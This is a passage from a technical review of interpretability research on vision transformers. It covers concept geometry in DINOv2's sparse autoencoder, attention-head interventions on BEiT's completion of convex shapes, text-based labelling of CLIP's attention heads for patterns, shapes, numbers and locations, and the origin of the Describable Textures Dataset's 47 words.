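The depth task revealed another kind of boundary. Fel and colleagues altered pictures in five ways, such as blurring them, suppressing shadows or warping the perspective, and recorded how the 100 most important depth entries responded. The entries fell into three rough groups. One depended on converging lines and perspective, another on shadows and soft gradients of light, and a third on abrupt changes between fine and coarse texture. Many entries depended on a mixture of these cues.

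The texture group resembles InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors. Blur behind a sharp object is a clue to both distance and the object's outline, so an entry that a depth probe uses may respond to the same contour as one that a segmentation probe uses. Clusters labelled "depth" and "boundary" can overlap because the labels come from the tasks rather than from the visual form.

The dictionary also contains pairs of entries that point in almost opposite directions. In one pair, one entry responds to vertical lines and the other to horizontal lines. Other pairs separate white shirts from black shirts, or a person on the left from a person on the right. The autoencoder cannot give an entry a negative strength, so it needs two entries to represent a property with two opposite values, even if that property lies along a single line in DINOv2's activations.

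The opposed horizontal and vertical directions may be part of a full circle of orientations. A natural code for a line at angle θ is the point (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), which goes around a circle once per half turn, after which a line looks the same. This code puts horizontal lines at (1, 0) and vertical lines at (−1, 0), with a cosine of −1 between them. Diagonal lines would be at (0, 1) and (0, −1), at right angles to both. The opposed pair fits either a single axis or a full circle, and checking the diagonals would distinguish the two.

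Plain cosine places vertical and horizontal lines as far apart as two features can be, although both are line orientations. A text model is likely to place the words "vertical" and "horizontal" close together, as with "symmetrical" and "asymmetrical". Clustering DINOv2's entries and the descriptors by cosine would therefore give different groups for these pairs, even if every label were correct. Taking the absolute value of the cosine would bring the opposed entries together.

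### Close in direction, seldom active together

Across the whole dictionary, Fel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between how strongly pairs of entries are active together (ZᵀZ) and how similar their directions are (DDᵀ). One measure therefore accounts for about 8% of the variance in the other. Similar directions among border entries are thus only weak evidence that they also fire on the same tokens, as a real group might.

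Even that may overstate the link. Adding up the products of matching numbers in the two matrices gives

tr(ZᵀZ DDᵀ) = tr(DᵀZᵀZD) ≈ tr(AᵀA)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal. The right-hand side is the total squared size of the activations, which is always positive. Fel and colleagues note that some positive relation may therefore follow from reconstruction itself.

They also looked for groups in ZᵀZ directly. Its eigenvalues declined smoothly. If the dictionary consisted of a few sets of entries that fire together and rarely with others, the matrix would have blocks, and its eigenvalues would include some large ones followed by a drop. The eigenvalue curve lay between those of a random matrix with the same sparsity and a shuffled version of the real matrix, so the pattern is not due to chance, but it has no clear divisions. The conference version describes the concept space as "weakly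 clustered".

This is evidence against DINOv2's features falling neatly into families, but it is weaker evidence against a border cluster in particular. A hundred entries are 0.3% of the dictionary and could form a tight group without leaving a visible gap in the eigenvalues of the whole. Also, with eight active entries per token, an autoencoder gains little from using two that are nearly parallel, so entries for similar contours may be close in direction because they replace one another on different images. A better test would measure co-activation among the border entries alone, across whole images instead of single tokens.

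### Regions instead of directions

Fel and colleagues think that the dictionary's departures from a set of nearly independent directions point to a different geometry, which they call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. On this view a concept is a landmark, or a region around several landmarks, and a token is a sum of a few mixtures. One mixture might place a patch near "rabbit" among animals, another near "brown" among colours and a third near "fluffy" among textures. In symbols,

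x = Σᵢ∈S zᵢAᵢ

where each Aᵢ is a set of landmarks, S is the small number of sets in use, and the weights in each zᵢ are non-negative and sum to one.

The way attention works gives a reason to expect this. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that sum to one, so its output lies in their convex hull. The layer then adds its heads' outputs together. If one head can produce any point between (0, 0) and (2, 0), and another any point between (0, 0) and (0, 1), their sums fill a rectangle two units wide and one high, which is the Minkowski sum of the two segments. This argument holds for the output of an attention layer, but a transformer also contains other, nonlinear layers, so its final output may have a different shape.

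The evidence from DINOv2 itself has three parts. A straight line between two tokens soon leaves the area where real tokens lie, while a path of short steps between neighbouring tokens stays close to them. About ten landmarks per image reconstruct the image's tokens at least as well as the sparse autoencoder does. Sorting the landmarks by which ones occur together reveals blocks in the matrix of their weights.

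None of this evidence is strong. A path that steps from one real token to the next can hardly stray far from real tokens. Fitting ten landmarks to one image is easier than fitting a dictionary to all images. Sorting a matrix by similarity tends to make blocks appear, and many curved shapes would pass the same tests. Fel and colleagues themselves call the evidence preliminary and observational. They also prove that the final activations do not determine the separate regions. For example, the rectangle above could also be the sum of two horizontal segments of length one and a vertical segment. Researchers would need the attention weights or earlier layers to recover the regions.

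If the hypothesis holds, the cosine between entries is a doubtful measure of whether border features belong together, because entries that point in different directions could be corners of one region. *Structuring Sparsity*, a later paper by Fel and colleagues that shares some of the same researchers, replaced single directions with blocks and applied them to DINOv3. Blocks of two to four directions described the model's activations in fewer bits than single directions did, and even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. The blocks also fired more evenly over neighbouring patches. These results support the idea that features have several dimensions, though such features need not be convex. They don't settle whether DINOv2's 50 border entries are 50 separate features or parts of a few.

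## Figure and ground in BEiT's codebook of image patches

Fel and colleagues inferred what DINOv2's entries do mostly from where they fire. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) instead intervened on BEiT, a vision transformer that learns by predicting hidden patches. They hid the notch in an arrowhead-like shape and checked whether BEiT filled it with the colour of the shape or of the background. Scaling down one attention head changed the prediction. Unlike DINOv2's "Elsewhere" entries, this result doesn't depend on a known class of object, because the shapes are abstract.

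### A vocabulary of 8,192 visual codes

BERT, the language model that inspired BEiT, learns by predicting hidden words from a fixed list. Image patches have no such list, so *BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses an existing tokenizer, a separate network that turns a picture into a 14 × 14 grid of codes. Each code is one of 8,192 in a codebook, and a decoder can turn the grid back into an approximate picture.

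During training, BEiT receives a photograph with about 40% of its patches hidden, in blocks of at least 16. The same learned vector stands in for every hidden patch. After 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, a classifier turns the final vector hᵢ at a hidden position into a probability for every code:

p(code | visible patches) = softmax(W_c hᵢ + b_c)

The expression in brackets gives each code a score, called a logit, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training raises the probability of the code that the tokenizer assigned to the original patch. *mc-BEiT* (2022) describes this as single-choice classification, because only one code counts as correct.

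Bao and colleagues also tried predicting raw pixels, which lowered ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning from 82.9% to 81.0%. They think pixel prediction uses up a model's capacity on fine, short-range detail.

The codebook is a vocabulary only in that it is a finite list. Its codes have numbers instead of names, and BEiT learns from photographs without captions or labels.

### Darts with a hidden notch

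A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Kanizsa and Gerbino described people's preference for convex figures in 1976.

A dart is a four-sided shape with one corner pushed inwards. Its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it, is a triangle. If S is the dart and H(S) the triangle, the notch is the difference between them:

M = H(S) \ S

Arnold and Gröbner generated 10,000 images of black darts on white, with random positions, orientations, sizes and angles, and hid the patches that cover M. BEiT completes the triangle if it predicts black codes there, and keeps the notch if it predicts white ones. Arnold and Gröbner report that BEiT reliably completes the triangle, but they don't give a percentage.

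### Tracing the prediction to individual heads

Because each component adds its output to a patch's running vector, the final scores are roughly a sum of contributions, although a normalisation step before the classifier rescales the total. Logit attribution uses this to estimate how much one component adds to the scores directly. For a head with output o, Arnold and Gröbner define

Attribution = (oᵀW)[figure codes] − (oᵀW)[ground codes]

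where W has one column per code. The figure codes are those for black patches and the ground codes those for white patches. A positive result favours the triangle and a negative one favours the notch.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, the black codes have the columns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4), and the white codes have (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.6). A head with output (2, 1) adds 2 to the score of each black code and 1 to the score of each white code. Its attribution is the black average minus the white average, or 2 − 1 = 1. A head with output (0, 3) adds an average of 0.6 to the black codes and 2.4 to the white ones, so its attribution is −1.8. The two attributions sum to −0.8, which favours the notch.

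When Arnold and Gröbner applied the formula to the running vector after each layer, the median stayed near zero until the last layer, where it moved towards the triangle. The spread between images also grew sharply there, partly because of a few outliers. The researchers suggest that the strength of the preference depends on the dart's shape, such as how sharp its angles are.

They interpret the values near zero as a balance between the two completions. But the earlier layers may hold the answer in a form that the codebook matrix can't detect, because training fits that matrix to the last layer's output. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, probes of 25 models, including BEiT, generally recovered figure and ground best from the middle layers. This shows that middle layers can hold figure-ground information well before any output, but the probes worked on visible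 patches, so they don't show when BEiT forms a completion for a hidden notch.

Among the early heads, only head 9 of layer 0 (the first layer) stood out, pushing weakly but consistently towards the triangle. Later heads pushed harder, some towards the triangle and others, such as head 6 of layer 9, towards the notch. Arnold and Gröbner conclude that the triangle wins because the contributions favouring it outweigh those favouring the notch, and that the bias builds up gradually until it crosses a threshold. This gradual build-up is hard to see in their layer results. If the contributions are summed, a jump at the last layer has to come from that layer's own components or from the rescaling, yet they found no significant direct effect from the attention or feed-forward parts of any layer.

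### Turning down one head

Attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the scores. A head in layer 0 can also alter what all the later layers do, and an intervention captures both effects. Arnold and Gröbner multiplied the output of head 9 by a factor α:

o → αo

They then compared BEiT's predicted code probabilities with two ideal outcomes, a filled notch (the triangle) and an empty one (the dart). They used Jensen-Shannon similarity, which depends on how far two probability distributions lie from their average. The unaltered model's predictions (α = 1) were closer to the triangle. With α = 0.3, the predictions were closer to the dart, and the notch reappeared in the reconstructed example.

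The paper doesn't report the size of this shift. If there were only two codes, one black and one white, the probability of black could cross the boundary by falling from 51% to 49% or from 95% to 5%.

A footnote says the researchers tried several heads one at a time, with α from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. That makes 41 values per head, or 205 settings if there were five heads. With so many attempts, some setting might cross the boundary even if the head had no special role. Head 9 was still a reasonable candidate, because attribution had already singled it out and the change went in the predicted direction. However, the paper doesn't report results for the other heads, a comparison with random heads, or a test on darts not used in the search. It also doesn't report whether BEiT still fills in ordinary photographs correctly with the head turned down.

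The technique comes from a study of language models, which separated the search from the test more clearly. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. They used 200 prompts to choose a head and a scale, then applied both to the full set of 62,992. In the most successful case, the model gave the false city 88% of the time and the memorised one 4% of the time.

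### Convexity or a preference for black

The intervention is good evidence that head 9 affects how BEiT fills the notch, but weaker evidence that the head has anything to do with convexity, because the convex completion is always black in these images. A head that made every hidden patch slightly darker would also have a positive attribution, and turning it down would also make the notch whiter.

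BEiT could also fill a dart's notch with black without representing convexity, by copying the most common colour along the border of the hidden region. The notch is a triangle with two sides against the black dart and one against the white background. Two sides of a triangle are always longer together than the third, so the hidden region borders more black than white.

This explanation is plausible because head 9 is in the first layer. When a hidden patch's vector enters that layer, it contains only the shared stand-in and the patch's position. The head can add a weighted average of the other patches' contents, but no earlier layer has combined their edges into a shape.

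White darts on a black background would help to separate the two explanations, because a head that favours convex shapes should then push towards white, while one that favours dark patches should still push towards black. Hiding some of the background beyond the notch would also make the border less one-sided.

Completing a shape is also different from assigning figure and ground. The dart is the figure in every image, whether or not BEiT fills its notch. The experiment tests how far BEiT extends the figure behind the mask, and this may depend on convexity even if BEiT doesn't determine which side of a visible contour is the figure.

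### Convexity in other masked-image models

Arnold and Gröbner cite Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, as earlier evidence that vision transformers favour convex figures. That study used a masked autoencoder (MAE), which fills in pixels instead of codes, and examined its internal activations instead of its completions. Across 1,495 photographs, the main direction of variation in these activations largely separated objects from their backgrounds. In a few drawings where a convex region met a concave one, such as a vase between two faces, the convex region fell on the object side. Adding a margin around one of the drawings reversed the assignment, so the surroundings mattered as well as the contour. The researchers call their evidence correlational, and only these few drawings bear on convexity.

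*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* provides evidence from many more images, using the same curve-divided pictures as for DINOv2. Each picture had a version with the two textures or colours swapped, so a preference for dark regions could not produce the result. A probe trained on photographs for BEiT-B, a 12-layer model, chose the convex side for 63.2% of patches, compared with 53.1% for a guess based on position alone. For shapes surrounded by background, it was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for position. Convexity therefore seems to be a modest cue in BEiT, and being surrounded a stronger one. This fits the dart results, since the dart encloses its notch on two sides.

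These BEiT models had further training on labelled photographs, unlike the original version, which fills in patches. Li, Wen and colleagues found that such training made several models less sensitive to a picture's overall arrangement. The probe results may therefore understate the original BEiT's convexity preference.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that masked-image models don't always produce the most convex completion. The researchers hid the place where one arm of a cross would be. A straight edge there continues the nearby contour, while an arm makes the cross symmetric but adds two inward corners, which make the outline less convex. MAE's completions were much closer to the version with the arm, with an average squared pixel error of 0.05, compared with 0.22 for the straight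 edge. The 72 variants included both dark crosses on light backgrounds and light crosses on dark ones.

The preference also depended on the training images. The researchers trained a copy of MAE further on texforms, images that keep some texture and coarse form but scramble the arrangement of objects. Its completions then matched the straight edge, with an error of 0.01 for the edge and 0.25 for the arm. A copy trained further for the same amount on ordinary photographs still favoured the arm.

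Li, Lin and colleagues also tested attention heads, with more of the controls that the dart experiment lacks. They used 24 images to rank the 128 heads in MAE's decoder by how much each helped to fill a gap in a line, then switched off the highest-ranked heads on 40 new images. Switching off one head eliminated about 17% of the difference in error between aligned and misaligned lines, and switching off 32 eliminated nearly all of it. Continuing a line seems to depend on many heads, although switching off so many may damage reconstruction in general.

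The heads that mattered most varied with the task. The top 16 for continuing a line included none of the top 16 for accurately completing the curved edges of an illusory square, and two of the top 16 for restoring the missing arm. Two random sets of 16 out of 128 would share two heads on average. These overlaps give little evidence of a common set of heads for visual form, though the tasks also differed in their masks and scoring.

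### Convexity in models trained with text

The same probes give some evidence of whether training with text changes the convexity preference. Unlike CLIP, BEiT-3 learns from masked images and masked text together. The table shows how often probes chose the convex side when trained on photographs and when trained directly on the divided images.

| Model | Trained with text | Probe from photographs | Probe from divided images |
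|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-B | no | 63.2% | 93.5% |
| BEiT-L | no | 65.9% | 96.3% |
| CLIP-B | yes | 67.5% | 91.5% |
| CLIP-L | yes | 68.5% | 93.1% |
| BEiT-3-B | yes | 63.1% | 96.3% |
| BEiT-3-L | yes | 73.0% | 97.7% |

BEiT-3-L has the strongest preference of all 25 models, but the smaller BEiT-3 is no different from BEiT-B. Training on text is evidently not necessary for the preference, and the models differ in too many other ways to tell whether it helps. In all six models, as in DINOv2, the second probe did far better than the first.

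No one appears to have tested figure and ground by scaling or removing attention heads in a model with a text encoder. In the closest experiment, *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) looked for heads in CLIP's image encoder and several vision-only models that link neighbouring patches more strongly when a contour runs smoothly from one to the next. They replaced the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with averages and measured whether a probe could still tell if two patches belonged to the same blob. In most models, the replacement lowered the probe's performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. This difference was typically larger than for random sets of heads, at least at one layer per model. They describe the results as positive but somewhat preliminary.

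*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a few attention heads in LLaVA-type models carry most of the information used to locate an object. Locating an object does not require a preference for convex shapes, so this result does not answer the question about figure and ground.

Researchers cannot run the dart experiment directly on CLIP, because it has no codebook and does not fill in patches. They could instead cover the notch with a grey patch and measure the picture's cosine similarity to "a triangle" and "an arrowhead" before and after turning down an attention head. This would connect words to a head involved in completing shapes, a connection that neither BEiT's codes nor Tartaglini and Lepori's probes can provide.

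## Attention heads in CLIP labelled with words for shape, texture and number

Each attention head in CLIP's image encoder adds a vector to the image's final position in the joint embedding space. Text vectors lie in the same space, so researchers can compare a head's contribution with words, which BEiT's numbered codes do not allow. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to label 64 heads. One head's labels describe patterns such as woven baskets and houndstooth, and another's describe shapes such as ovals and triangles. Words for repetition and outline therefore seem to correspond to different parts of the network. Later studies support many of the labels, but have tested those for places and colours more than those for visual form.

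### Splitting the image vector into heads and patches

Gandelsman and colleagues studied three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They did most of their work on ViT-L, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Alongside the patch tokens, the encoder has a class token, and its final vector becomes the image vector. Each layer adds two outputs to this token's running vector, one from attention (a) and one from a feed-forward network (m). If the token starts as z⁰, it ends as

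z⁰ + Σₗ aˡ + Σₗ mˡ

A matrix P then projects the result into the joint space. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so the image vector is

M(I) = Pz⁰ + Σₗ Paˡ + Σₗ Pmˡ

The attention terms split further. Head h in layer l gives each token i a weight α, multiplies the token's vector by the head's own matrix W, and adds up the results. The contribution of patch i through that head is therefore

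cᵢˡʰ = P αᵢˡʰ Wˡʰ zᵢˡ⁻¹

Summing c over patches gives a head's contribution, and summing over layers and heads gives a patch's contribution. Every c lies in the joint space, so its dot product with a text vector measures how much that patch and head raise or lower the image's match with the text. The encoder also normalises the final vector, so Gandelsman and colleagues record the scale used for each image and include it in P to keep the sum exact.

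Replacing some of the terms with their averages over ImageNet pictures and measuring zero-shot accuracy showed which terms matter. In zero-shot classification, CLIP picks the class whose name, placed in a short sentence, has the text vector most similar to the image vector. Replacing all the feed-forward terms lowered ViT-L's accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%, while the smaller ViT-B fell from 70.22% to 67.04% and the larger ViT-H from 77.95% to 76.30%. Replacing the early attention terms also made little difference, but replacing those of the last four layers reduced accuracy drastically. This leaves 4 × 16 = 64 heads to explain in ViT-L.

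Like logit attribution in BEiT, these replacements measure only direct effects, so an early layer that detects edges for later heads to use would look unimportant.

### How TEXTSPAN chooses its texts

TEXTSPAN is the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues use to label a head. It starts with the head's contributions for many pictures and the vectors of a pool of candidate texts, projected onto the space that the contributions span. Each round has three steps:

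1. Take the dot product of every text with every contribution, and choose the text whose dot products vary most across pictures.
2. Subtract from every contribution the part that lies along the chosen text.
3. Subtract the same part from every remaining text.

Suppose a head contributes (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1) for three pictures, and the pool holds "woven" at (1, 0), "striped" at (0.8, 0.6) and "dotted" at (0, 1). The dot products with "woven" are 3, −3 and 0, which have a variance of 6. The variance is 3.92 for "striped" and 0.22 for "dotted", so TEXTSPAN picks "woven".

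Subtracting the part along "woven" leaves contributions of (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). "Striped" shrinks to (0, 0.6), while "dotted" stays at (0, 1). Both now point the same way, but "dotted" is longer, so its variance is higher, at 0.22 compared with 0.08 for "striped". The final list is "woven" and "dotted". "Striped" is left out because it overlaps with "woven", even though it explained about 18 times as much variance as "dotted" in the first round.

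The output is a set of texts that together span the head's variation, not a list of synonyms or best-matching words. A word's absence from the set doesn't show that the head doesn't respond to that property. The variance also doesn't depend on sign. The contribution (−3, 0) points away from "woven" as strongly as (3, 0) points towards it, so a label marks an axis along which the head's contributions vary.

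Gandelsman and colleagues tested the texts by replacing each head's contribution with its projection onto 60 of them, and all other terms with averages. ViT-L still reached 72.77% accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the texts' meanings matter. Each contribution is a vector of 768 numbers, but *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rank of each head's matrix as 64. A head's contributions therefore vary in only about 64 dimensions, and 60 independent directions would capture most of that variation whatever the texts meant. Better evidence is that sentences written by ChatGPT gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors for every number of texts from 10 to 60.

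### Heads for patterns, shapes and numbers

In ViT-L, the first five texts for one head describe pointillism, woven baskets, barcodes, houndstooth and quilted fabric. The paper's main text and appendix give different positions for this head. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) lists a "Patterns" head at the appendix's position, head 0 of layer 22 (counting from 0). Head 1 of the same layer has the texts "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval", "Rectangular object" and "A sphere". A third head, in layer 23, has texts that mention six subjects, four people and the numbers 3, 10 and fifteen.

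TEXTSPAN's selection method makes these themes more convincing. It picks each new text to explain variation that the earlier ones left over, so if the five pattern texts had nearly the same vector, picking the first would have ruled out the others. The pattern head's output apparently varies along several separate directions, all related to pattern. Such a head is better described as a group of features than as one feature, although the directions in the group share a component and need not have high cosine similarity.

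The visual property that unites each group is less clear. Houndstooth repeats at regular intervals, but the bars of a barcode vary in width and spacing, and the dots of a pointillist painting follow no grid, so the texture head might respond to any dense arrangement of small marks. All five shapes have mirror symmetry, so the list offers no contrast with asymmetric shapes. Recognizing "a sphere" may depend on shading as much as on outline. The number texts mix groups of people with written numerals, which require different visual skills to recognize.

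As a check, Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved the pictures for which a head's contribution best matched its top text, and the pictures fitted the descriptions. They also mapped which image patches contribute to a text's direction. For "isosceles triangle" in the shape head, the regions with triangles contributed most. These examples illustrate the labels but don't measure how often they hold.

Texts about ceramic patterns, mosaics and typographic patterns also appear among the top five for three other heads, next to unrelated texts about places or facial expressions. Another head's texts describe a pair, a trio, five subjects and seven people. "Image with woven fabric design" appears in a head that Madasu and colleagues label "Material", together with texts about carved wood and shattered glass. Woven fabric is both a material and a pattern, so the text alone doesn't show which property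 the head represents.

Gentile and colleagues reached similar labels without using pictures to find each head's directions. They used singular value decomposition to find the output directions in which a head's matrix has the strongest effect, then described each direction as a combination of a few concepts. In the "Material" head, separate directions stood for steel, paper and glass. Other heads had directions for several colours or several letters. The algorithm favours concepts that resemble those already chosen for a direction, which partly explains why the concepts within a direction agree, but not why the directions within a head do.

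Gentile and colleagues report that many roles match those from TEXTSPAN, based on reading the two sets of labels. They also found colour and location heads in other CLIP models, but they give no example of a shape head that recurs across models. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that other later work also found heads for letters in the late layers.

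### Separating objects from backgrounds

Summing the contributions by patch instead of by head makes it possible to map how strongly each part of a picture matches a text. Gandelsman and colleagues took the dot product of each patch's total contribution with the vector of a text such as "An image of a dog". They subtracted the average map over all ImageNet classes, then applied a threshold to separate the object from the background.

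On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines, the maps classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best of six earlier methods on this measure. Their mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover, was 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method on that measure.

This method links a word to the patches of an object, which the border entries in DINOv2 did not do, but it relies on the object's name. It finds the patches that increase the picture's similarity to "dog" in CLIP, and these happen to cover much of the dog. The test does not require CLIP to determine which side of an unfamiliar contour is the figure. Attention can also place information about an object in background patches, as DINOv2's "Elsewhere" entries showed, so the pixels selected outside the correct region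 might include some of these as well as ordinary errors.

### Removing the location heads

A label is more useful if it predicts what happens when a head is removed. Gandelsman and colleagues tested TEXTSPAN labels this way on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP often mistakes a landbird over water for a waterbird. The researchers used the labels to find heads for geographical places and types of scene, then replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages.

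In ViT-L, accuracy on landbirds over water, the worst of the four groups, rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 66.2% to 77.8%, and the two matching groups changed by at most one percentage point. Replacing ten random heads raised the worst-group accuracy to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. The labels therefore helped, although part of the gain might have come without them. In ViT-H, the worst-group accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%, and accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%.

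Two later studies repeated the test on ViT-L and got smaller gains. Gentile and colleagues raised accuracy from 47.9% to 68.0% by setting the heads' contributions to zero. Removing individual directions within heads, chosen by their own labels, gave 70.6%, while removing random directions gave 45.1%. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy from 44.5% to 61.8% with TEXTSPAN. On a second dataset, with photographs of 45 kinds of animal against misleading backgrounds, the same approach lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 62.5%. Location heads may carry information that helps to identify animals, or the heads that mislead CLIP may differ between the two datasets.

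Yeo and colleagues also question what the labels mean. They located heads by comparing CLIP's right and wrong answers, and asked CLIP to name the background instead of the bird. Removing one set of heads made CLIP much worse at this. Removing another set, which had contributed to the errors about birds, had much less effect. They conclude that the second set links birds with backgrounds instead of simply representing the background. Someone labelling the heads from a list of texts about habitats would probably call both sets "location".

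Madasu and colleagues provide more specific evidence for location labels. When they switched off the location heads in a ViT-B model, its accuracy at naming the country where a photograph was taken fell from 22.8% to 14.1%. Switching off heads for unrelated concepts had little effect.

None of these experiments removes the pattern or shape head by itself. Gentile and colleagues come closest, by strengthening directions whose concepts resembled the classes of the Describable Textures Dataset and weakening the others. Accuracy on textures rose from 50.1% to 50.9%, compared with 49.9% for random changes. The increase fits the labels, but its size is weak evidence about any one head.

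*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to the language model inside LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA. The method ranks heads by how much of their variation a given list of words explains. The researchers then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. Reversing 16 heads chosen for texture words only weakly affected texture classification, but reversing 32 disrupted it. For quantity words, reversing 16 heads removed nearly all such words from captions, while a measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. This is better evidence about number words than about a visual sense of number, because a head that helps to produce the word "three" does not necessarily count anything.

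The drawing of the banded vase could be used to test CLIP more directly. Spacing the bands unevenly should change the pattern head's contribution more than the shape head's, while denting one side of the vase should change the shape head's more. Removing the pattern head should then affect only CLIP's match with "evenly striped", and removing the shape head should affect only its match with "dented".

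### Six CLIP models compared

In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) applied TEXTSPAN to the last four layers of six models to see whether clear roles are common. They labelled five heads by hand and gave these to ChatGPT as examples for labelling the rest. Their entanglement score, which measures how often heads share a label, was 0.34 and 0.36 for the two ViT-L models and between 0.44 and 0.54 for the four smaller ones.

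Their association score is the share of heads with at least three of five texts that fit the label, as judged by hand. In the 2025 study, three language models made this judgement instead, and a text counted only if all three agreed that it fit. The last two columns of the table come from that study. The first of these columns is the sum of the study's published shares for three, four and five fitting texts.

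| Model | Training data | At least 3 texts fit (2024) | At least 3 texts fit (2025) | All 5 texts fit (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | OpenAI | 44% | 75% | 17% |
| ViT-B-32 | DataComp | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| ViT-B-16 | OpenAI | 35% | 79% | 21% |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION | 17% | 77% | 27% |
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 45% | 66% | 25% |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION | 56% | 84% | 33% |

The two sets of figures differ widely. For ViT-B-16 trained on LAION, 17% of heads meet the criterion in the first set and 77% meet the same criterion in the second. The judges may account for part of the difference, although one of the researchers checked 100 texts from each of three models and agreed closely with the judges. Vague labels are another likely cause. The 2025 list of fully consistent heads includes some labelled "Descriptive", "Visual" and "Subjects", which would fit almost any description of a picture.

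The 2024 paper concludes that larger models are easier to interpret. Its scores support this, though only narrowly for OpenAI's ViT-L. In the 2025 figures, however, that model has a smaller share of heads with at least three fitting texts than three of the four smaller models. Model size may affect the results less than the choice of labels and judges.

Among the fully consistent heads, "Patterns" and "Shapes" appear for only one model, the ViT-L trained on LAION that Gandelsman and colleagues had studied. OpenAI's ViT-L has a "Patterns" head with three fitting texts. The texts for a "Textures" head in ViT-B-16 describe a furry animal and synthetic fabric, but also a street scene, a sunset and a white backdrop. The published lists leave out heads with two or four fitting texts, so they may miss some shape heads. Still, they show colour and location heads in most of the models, but clearly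 separate pattern and shape heads in only one.

Madasu and colleagues also built CLIP-InterpreT, an application for inspecting heads in these models. A user can upload a picture and do five things:

- find similar pictures using all the heads that share a label, such as "colours"
- map which parts of the picture match a text according to one head
- contrast the maps for two texts, such as "tornado" and "thunderstorm"
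- find the pictures most similar to the uploaded one according to one head
- find the pictures that best match a text according to one head

In one example, the colour heads matched a picture of a tiger with others in orange, black and green. The tool makes it easy to look for counterexamples to a label, but the published examples do not measure how often the labels fail.

### Word lists, early layers and heads without a role

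TEXTSPAN can only return texts from its pool, and Gandelsman and colleagues used a pool of 3,498 sentences. They had ChatGPT generate a first set, then asked it for more examples of patterns they had noticed, including colours and letters. A head that responds to a property missing from the pool is still labelled with the closest texts available. A property with many sentences in the pool also has more chances to fill a head's list than one with few.

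Gentile and colleagues compared this pool with ConceptNet, a collection of 1.35 million concepts. Combinations of ConceptNet entries reproduced the heads' directions more closely with all three selection methods they tested. The researchers also point out that a head may get the wrong label because the picture collection lacks some kind of object. A fair test of a shape head would therefore vary both the words and the pictures, adding terms such as "jagged outline" and pictures of irregular shapes.

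Gandelsman and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not study indirect effects, which may be the main way early heads matter. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) switched off heads one at a time in Chinese-CLIP, a version of CLIP for Chinese text. The model's average success at matching a caption to the right picture stayed between 79.8% and 80.2% for 29 of the 30 heads in the first three layers, and was 78.8% for the other. Individual early heads therefore seem dispensable for this task, but several heads may do the same job, and retrieving photographs by caption hardly tests the perception of contours.

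Many heads have no clear role. One head in layer 21 is labelled with texts about dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may represent no coherent property, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or that several heads may have a role only in combination. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) offers another reason, at least for the convolutional version of CLIP. The model has few heads compared with the number of concepts it may learn, so each head has to encode several. The paper therefore splits each head's contribution by the neurons that feed into it and compares each neuron-head pair with text. If ViT models are similar, "shape" and "pattern" may be convenient names for whole heads, while the features for "oval" or "woven" are smaller parts within them.

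## Words for repeated patterns in CLIP and larger models

CLIP's pattern head got its labels, such as houndstooth and woven baskets, from an algorithm that searched a pool of sentences. A list of words that people chose and matched to pictures makes models easier to compare. The usual list for repeated patterns comes from the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), which has 47 words, including "striped", "woven" and "dotted", and 120 pictures for each.

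### How people chose the 47 words

In the 1990s, Bhushan, Rao and Lohse identified 98 English words for textures. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) cut this list to 47 in *Describing Textures in the Wild*. They dropped words such as "corrugated", which describes the shape of a surface, and "messy", which may not correspond to anything visible. They also merged words with similar meanings, such as "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed".

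The researchers searched Google and Flickr for the words and found about 100,000 candidate pictures. Crowd workers removed poor images and voted on whether the word fitted each of the rest. For each word, the researchers checked the 200 or so pictures with the most votes and kept 120, for a total of 5,640.

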